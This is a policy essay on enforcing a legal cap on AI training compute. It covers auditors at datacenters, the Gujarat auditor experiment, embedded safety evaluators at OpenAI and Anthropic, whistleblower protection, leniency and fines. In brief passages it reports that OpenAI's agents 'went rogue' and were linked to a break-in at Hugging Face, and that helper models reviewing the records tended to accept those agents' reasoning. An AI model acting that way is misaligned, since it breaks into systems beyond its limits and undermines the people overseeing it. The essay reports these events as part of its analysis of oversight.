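An American company can often turn away an inspector who doesn't have a warrant. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case because the agency doesn't have to suspect anybody of a violation, as long as it chose the site under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every cluster above a certain size. But it's doubtful that an inspection warrant would allow auditors to keep an office at a datacenter all year.

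The Court lets the government inspect businesses without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It would probably refuse to add datacenters too, at least until they had been closely regulated for some time. It also held in *Patel* that a business must have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before it can be punished for refusing. A demand for logs should therefore come with a quick route to a judge, and the operator should have to hand over hashes of the logs at once so that it can't edit them during the challenge without being caught.

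The operating licence from the previous section would avoid most of this. Congress could make consent to on-site auditors a condition of the licence, much as nuclear plants accept resident inspectors. Courts sometimes strike down conditions that have little to do with a permit's purpose, but letting auditors check a training cap is closely tied to a permit to train under that cap.

Property rights set further limits. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California owed farmers compensation for requiring them to let union organisers onto their land, but said the government may still make access for inspections a condition of a licence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it treated trade secrets as property, so a government that promised confidentiality and then published a developer's secrets might have to compensate the developer.

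Foreign inspectors would face more obstacles. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors to visit American plants, but the 1998 law that put the treaty into effect requires a warrant when the owner refuses consent. It also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would very likely ask for both provisions in an AI treaty, and another country could then demand the same right to refuse.

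Courts are wary of private companies that exercise government authority, so if a private firm supplies the auditors, a government official should issue any order to stop a run. The developer should get a hearing within days, because a frontier run that sits idle for a month may be worth little even if the developer wins.

### Who should employ the auditors

| Employer | Main advantage | Main danger |
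|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Can pay for scarce skills and hire quickly | Wants more business from the companies it audits |
| National regulator | Has legal powers and sells nothing | May share its government's wish for the developer to succeed |
| International body | Answers to many countries | Needs the host state's consent, and members may block action |
| Rival state | Has little reason to hide a breach | Has good reason to steal secrets or raise false alarms |

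For a national cap, the regulator should employ the core team itself. It can call in private specialists for work it can't staff, as long as it chooses and pays them. A government that pays its engineers a fraction of what AI companies offer will lose the good ones to the companies they inspect. A levy on developers could pay for a special salary scale.

Under a treaty, each government might protect its own companies, and the earlier model suggests that any fine it set on them would then have little effect. The best solution is to use inspectors from the rival state. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors could watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years, but the inspectors stayed out of the workshops. They mostly measured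 what left through the gate and sometimes looked inside it.

AI auditors can't work only from the gate, because a datacenter's products leave by cable. A workable split would let the rival state's inspectors count chips, check seals and read total consumption. An international team, or a secure cluster that both states had inspected, would handle job records and re-runs. Both inspectorates should see the final accounts, and if they disagreed, neither government could settle the question alone.

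### How auditors lose their independence

Auditors usually start out honest, but they may come to depend on the company for their fees, their next job, or help understanding what they see, and people who work together for years also become friends. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit, made lead audit partners rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditors' work.

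Resident inspectors don't sell anything, but their agency can still become too considerate of the companies it regulates. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they suspected cracks near the top of its reactor. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to spare the owner financial harm. The resident inspectors were on site while the damage grew but didn't recognize what it meant.

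Seven years is probably too long for a posting at a datacenter. Equipment changes every year or two, so an auditor's knowledge of one site soon becomes outdated, and by Tirole's argument a long posting gives a secret promise more time to be kept. But an auditor who leaves after six months won't know what normal operation looks like. Postings of about two years, with staggered departures, would keep some local knowledge in the team. The limits on shares and later jobs suggested in the previous section should apply to auditors too.

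Rules like these are common, but there is little experimental evidence on which of them work. The best comes from a pollution study.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine the factory, or close it and cut off its power.

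Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board. They took 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to the new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other factories kept the old system. The new rules changed several things at once:

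- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon after the audit. These repeat inspections are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

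The old system was largely worthless. Auditors repeatedly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were often well above it. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

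Factories under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest drop relative to how widely factories differ. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Nobody had raised the fines or tightened the limits. In the earlier model's terms, the new rules raised the chance of detection, and some factories decided that breaking the limit was no longer worthwhile. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

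The same four researchers ran a related experiment on the board's own inspectors, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories, but average pollution hardly changed. When inspectors chose where to go, they had already been visiting the factories they suspected most, so the extra visits went mainly to factories that were not bad enough to punish. A datacenter regulator should therefore keep some of its auditors' time for following up suspicions rather than spend it all on random checks.

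### What may not carry over to datacenters

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many licensed auditors, but a cap on training would apply to perhaps a dozen developers, and few people outside them know how frontier training works. If three firms do all the audits, a developer can guess who is coming and try to stay on good terms with all three. It might also buy one. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Goodfire reportedly declined. The regulator could reduce these risks by randomly assigning individual auditors instead of firms, and by training new auditors before a cap takes effect.

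A developer can also have far more money at stake than a factory in Gujarat, which saved a modest amount by keeping a pliable auditor. In the earlier worked example, a developer that had broken the cap by accident could gain $6.5 billion if an auditor with a salary of $300,000 stayed silent. A fixed fee removes the everyday pressure to please a client, but the developer could offer a bribe many times larger than the fee. Auditors should therefore work in pairs that change often, and no single person should be able to alter a reading.

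Back-checks need a different design too. The engineers in Gujarat could re-measure a chimney because the factory was still burning the same fuel, but nobody can re-measure the power that chips drew last week. A back-check team would instead have to install second meters on a random fifth of the power feeds, move them regularly, and keep their locations from the auditors. An auditor who falsified one feed would then have an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice. But hiding a training run on 2,000 chips would require falsifying about 16 feeds if each served 128 chips, and the chance that none of them had a second meter would be under 3 per cent.

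Finally, Duflo and her colleagues tested their changes as a package, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A regulator that adopted only the central pool, for instance, could not count on the same result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began letting outsiders work on their premises in 2026, but to audit model safety rather than compute use. Safety auditors assess what a model might do and whether the safeguards would stop it. Compute auditors check how many operations went into a model and whether other runs took place. Neither audit can replace the other, because a model can be safe even if its training run was illegal, or dangerous even if the run was legal.

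The first of these visits followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the three came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. But *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, says OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to one week of an episode that lasted two months.

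METR took no fee for this investigation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it accepts no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, and admits that the free use and its access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship". *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) says the free use was worth about $400,000 in this investigation, because three people could not read the records without help from AI models. Those models were similar to the ones under investigation, and Wijk told The Indian Express that they tended to accept the rogue agents' reasoning. Compute auditors will also need software to sort logs, and the regulator should supply it.

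In September Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same with "employee-like access". The agreements the companies have signed since then vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
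| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | The first covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |

Of Anthropic's outside evaluators, METR has the most access and the strongest rights to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material.

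OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

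In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. For instance, none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That is a fair response for a pilot, but a company under a legal cap would have stronger reasons to restrict its auditors than OpenAI has now, so the law has to set the terms of a compute audit.

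Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closest to the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic deserves credit for stating the funding problem openly, but nobody has yet set up a pooled fund.

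Outside evaluators also have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and got four. The voluntary standard it follows says 20 are often necessary.

### Whether any of these arrangements covers compute

The White House accord calls for four layers of control: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. They cover what models can do, how they behave and whether they break into other systems. As reported, none covers how much computation a company uses. The accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

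Another gap is that Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the datacenters where OpenAI and Anthropic train, are not signatories. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

State measures would strengthen outside audits, but they too seem to concern safety. Illinois's SB 315 is meant to require independent audits of the largest developers, and these audits appear to test a company's safety plans and whether it follows them, not its FLOP totals. In California, Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join and that people could use to report auditors' misconduct. A register could help a compute regulator find qualified auditors and exclude dishonest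 ones, but it would not give auditors a right to enter a datacenter.

METR's work comes closest to a compute audit. At OpenAI, it will examine saved copies and records from one very large run, which should at least show that the run exists. At Anthropic, it may see compute figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as an example of what the company can't publish, and says the company instead gives evaluators deep access to its information. But model architecture is off limits. If that includes the number of parameters, METR couldn't use the standard formula to check a FLOP total.

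Another obstacle is that the evaluators work in the developers' offices, while the chips are in places such as Abilene and Memphis, often under another company's control. To turn these arrangements into a compute audit, the developers would have to let the evaluators see their job schedules and chip-hours, and the datacenter operators would have to let auditors in to count the chips and read the meters.

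## Protecting insiders who report, and setting penalties

Many of a developer's employees already know what auditors have to work out from seals, meters and samples. A separate datacenter operator can report a breach, but when the developer runs its own datacenter, only its own people can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, alongside human audits, software and hardware. Baker and colleagues add that such protection needs no new technology, so a regulator could start with it while engineers are still testing the meters.

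### How many people would have to keep quiet

Baker and colleagues counted 287 people in the developer's credits for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most datacenter workers and suppliers' staff, and the GPT-4 list leaves out Microsoft's engineers.

Let n be the number of people who know that a run breaks the cap, and r the chance that any one of them reports it. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one report is:

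1 − (1 − r)^n

| People who know | r = 0.1 per cent | r = 1 per cent | r = 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 50 | 5 per cent | 39 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 287 | 25 per cent | 94 per cent | Almost certain |
| 1,254 | 71 per cent | Almost certain | Almost certain |

In the earlier worked example, a company broke the cap because the regulator had only a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and a 42 per cent chance was needed to deter it. If 287 employees knew, and each had a one in a thousand chance of speaking up, the chance that the regulator or an employee would expose the breach would be about 47 per cent. With 50 employees it would be 33 per cent, which is too low.

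A strict cap leaves fewer people who could report a violation. A thousand H100s are enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and ten engineers might be able to run them. Even in a large team, most people see only their own part of the work, so they may know that training is under way without knowing how much compute it uses in total. Baker and colleagues warn that a company could restrict the secret to a small group that it vets and watches. They also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would further reduce the number of people who could report, although people would probably still build and maintain the datacenters.

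### Why the formula is too hopeful

Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report, because they own the same shares, fear the same managers and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the whole workforce is too frightened or too loyal to report anything, and a 40 per cent chance that each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. With 287 employees, the chance of at least one report is 38 per cent, and adding more employees can never raise it above 40 per cent. If all employees decided independently, each with the same average 0.4 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 68 per cent.

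An employee may also have a lot of money to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who joined early could lose far more.

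### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also helped investigate it.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the dismissals in detail. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company started looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who had studied the break-in. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal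 messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says that the researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found more than the researchers had described in public. OpenAI also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

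Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

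Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. They asked it to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing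 had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks a model's design, and OpenAI may have good reasons to keep an employment matter private. But other employees also can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR. That has not happened so far, and METR still has two assessments of OpenAI planned.

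None of the three was reporting a breach of a training limit, but an engineer considering reporting one would probably remember what happened to them. A law could remove some of the doubt by stating that talking to the regulator or its auditors about compute never counts as a leak. It could also require a company to give written reasons for a dismissal, and to prove them if the employee had recently made a report.

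The phone checks also show that employees may not feel safe using an anonymous tip line. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send all relevant staff to an office secured by the regulator, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who made a report. There, employees could read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the regulator can see. They could then say whether those parts were correct, even if they knew nothing about the rest of the run. The company and the regulator would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, to protect trade secrets. If 287 people each made a one-hour visit every quarter, the visits would take less working time than one full-time job.

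### What the law protects in late 2026

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that they do little for people who report dangerous but legal activity. A run cap would help because breaking it would be illegal. California's general labour law already protects employees who report a suspected violation to the government or a supervisor.

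California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law protects reports to state and federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so if a training cap relied on private auditors, the law would have to name them as protected recipients.

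From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. An employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports, which an employee could use to report a false FLOP estimate. But EU law would probably give little protection to someone working at a datacenter in Texas.

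The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate without a full vote in late September 2026, but it is still pending. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It would give them six years to file a claim but offers no rewards.

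Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. If Congress replaces the state laws, the federal law should protect employees at least as well.

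### Paying people to report

Laws against retaliation at best leave an honest employee no worse off, and they often fail to do that. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs.

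Dyck and his colleagues also found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, but only 14 per cent in industries where they could not sue on the government's behalf. Such suits are often possible in health care because the government pays many of the bills, and the employee can keep part of the money recovered. The researchers found no sign that these rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, and the study could include only discovered frauds, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

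The SEC has run a reward scheme since 2011. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. In the year to September 2023, the SEC awarded almost $600 million to 68 people, including about $279 million to one of them. Baker and colleagues estimate from this that tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines. The scheme has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these cases the SEC would have discovered anyway. The SEC also receives many useless tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received in 2024.

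A training cap would need its own reward scheme, because the health-care suits depend on the government having lost money. On a $12 billion fine, the SEC's percentages would give $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion, far more than an employee would need to justify the risk of reporting. Suppose an engineer stands to lose $10 million in shares and pay, and thinks the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of proving the breach. An award of $34 million would cover that risk. The regulator should pay only when other evidence confirms the report, and should pay more for early reports, so that employees don't wait for the breach to grow.

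### Leniency for the first company to confess

Competition authorities use leniency to break up cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has not prosecuted the first cartel member to confess, as long as it meets certain conditions. The others face the full penalties, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) examined all the department's cartel cases over 20 years. The number of discovered cartels rose just after the 1993 change and then fell below its earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. These estimates depend on his model, because nobody can count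 the cartels that were never discovered.

A developer and a separate operator that hide a breach together are in a similar position. In the worked example, an operator that has already taken a side payment faces a $2 billion fine if it confesses but an average loss of $0.6 billion if it stays silent. Leniency would remove the fine, making confession cheaper.

A developer that confesses should still have to give up the illegal model. Otherwise it could break the cap, keep the $5 billion gain and escape punishment by reporting itself. If it had to give up the model, confessing would cost it $5 billion, while staying silent would carry a 30 per cent chance of losing both the model and $10 billion in fines, or $4.5 billion on average. The developer would stay silent if it fully trusted the operator to do the same. But if it thought there was even a 5 per cent chance that the operator would confess,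 silence would cost slightly more than $5 billion on average, so it would do better to confess first.

Leniency gives shareholders less reason to confess. Leaving aside the value of the model, an operator that owns 14 per cent of the developer would lose $1.4 billion through its shares if it confessed, and $1.02 billion on average if it stayed silent. It would confess only if the regulator also paid it a reward.

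A company acting alone has no partner that might confess first. The regulator could still waive the fine for a company that reports itself, which makes sense for accidental breaches. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, staying silent would cost the company $5.1 billion on average, counting the $12 billion fine and the loss of the $5 billion model. Reporting would cost it only the model. If the regulator waived only half the fine, reporting would cost $11 billion, and the company would hide the breach unless it thought its chance of being caught was at least about two in three.

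A regulator can recreate some of the pressure by offering leniency to individuals, as the Justice Department has done in cartel cases since 1994. An engineer who helped prepare a false report could avoid prosecution by being the first to admit it, and the company would lose its chance of leniency once an employee came forward. Managers who discovered a breach would then have to report it before any of their staff did to keep that chance.

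### How the EU's maximum fine compares with the gain

The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other countries may copy this maximum, although the EU didn't choose it with a cap on training runs in mind. The table shows the largest gain from an illegal run that such a fine would deter. Its turnover figures are round numbers; for comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $400 billion in 2025.

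| Chance of detection | Share of turnover | Turnover of $20 billion | Turnover of $100 billion | Turnover of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.15 per cent | $0.03 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | $0.06 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 30 per cent | 0.9 per cent | $0.18 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 per cent | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
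| 100 per cent | 3 per cent | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |

If an illegal run is worth $5 billion, the fine deters only the largest company, and only when the chance of detection is above 42 per cent. The other two would gain from the breach even if the regulator always caught them. A new developer with billions of dollars in investment but no sales would risk just €15 million. Turnover is a poor basis for fining such companies because it reflects last year's sales, while the value of a new model lies mostly in the future.

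EU competition law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. A 10 per cent fine would be $40 billion for the largest company, which would deter it if the chance of detection were above 12.5 per cent. For a fast-growing developer, a legislature could base the fine on market value instead.

### Deletion, suspension, chips and personal liability

Other penalties could partly replace a larger fine. The table adds two of them to the $12 billion fine in the single-company example and keeps the 30 per cent chance of detection. The assumed cost of a ban on large training runs is that of leaving 200,000 H100s idle at $2 an hour each, or $3.5 billion a year.

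| Penalty if the regulator catches the breach | Average result of breaking the cap |
|---|---|
| Fine only | Gain of $1.4 billion |
| Fine, and deletion after the model has earned half its value | Gain of $0.65 billion |
| Fine, and a one-year ban on large runs | Gain of $0.35 billion |
| Fine, and deletion before the model has earned anything | Loss of $0.1 billion |

**Deletion** has the great advantage that the regulator doesn't need to know what the model is worth. The developer could keep the last copy it saved before the run passed the cap, so it would lose only what it gained illegally. There is some precedent for this, as in 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition software it had developed from users' photos without proper consent.

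An order to delete an illegally trained model has to come early, because deletion does nothing once the developer has published the weights. Deletion is also hard to verify, since an employee could carry out a copy of the weights on a drive. The order should cover any models trained using the illegal one.

Deletion is more effective when insiders report violations, so the accompanying fine can be smaller. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the fine has to be at least $11.7 billion. If employees' reports raise that chance to 47 per cent, a fine of about $5.5 billion is enough.

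**Suspending the licence** for large runs prevents a second breach while the regulator investigates the first. It may cost the developer less than the figure assumed in the table, because the developer could use its chips to serve customers instead. It could cost much more if competitors moved ahead in the meantime. Suspension is best suited to a developer that blocks auditors or breaks meters, since the regulator can no longer check what that developer is training.

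**Cutting off chips** works slowly, because the company keeps the ones it has. It can also take a long time to begin. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, a datacenter company in Singapore, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign buyers it names. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after months of investigation. A government would need a different law to cut off a domestic developer.

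**Personal liability** punishes the people who make the decision, whereas shareholders pay the company's fine. Under American law, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the act was wilful. A similar rule could apply to whoever signs the compute report. Prosecutors would have to prove what that person knew, which is difficult in a large organisation. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

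Executives might also avoid learning the total so that they could sign honestly. The law should therefore require signatories to make reasonable checks, and it should punish those who don't, even if prosecutors can't prove they lied. Junior staff who followed instructions should be safe from prosecution if they report the breach before the regulator discovers it, since otherwise the threat of prison would give them another reason to keep quiet.
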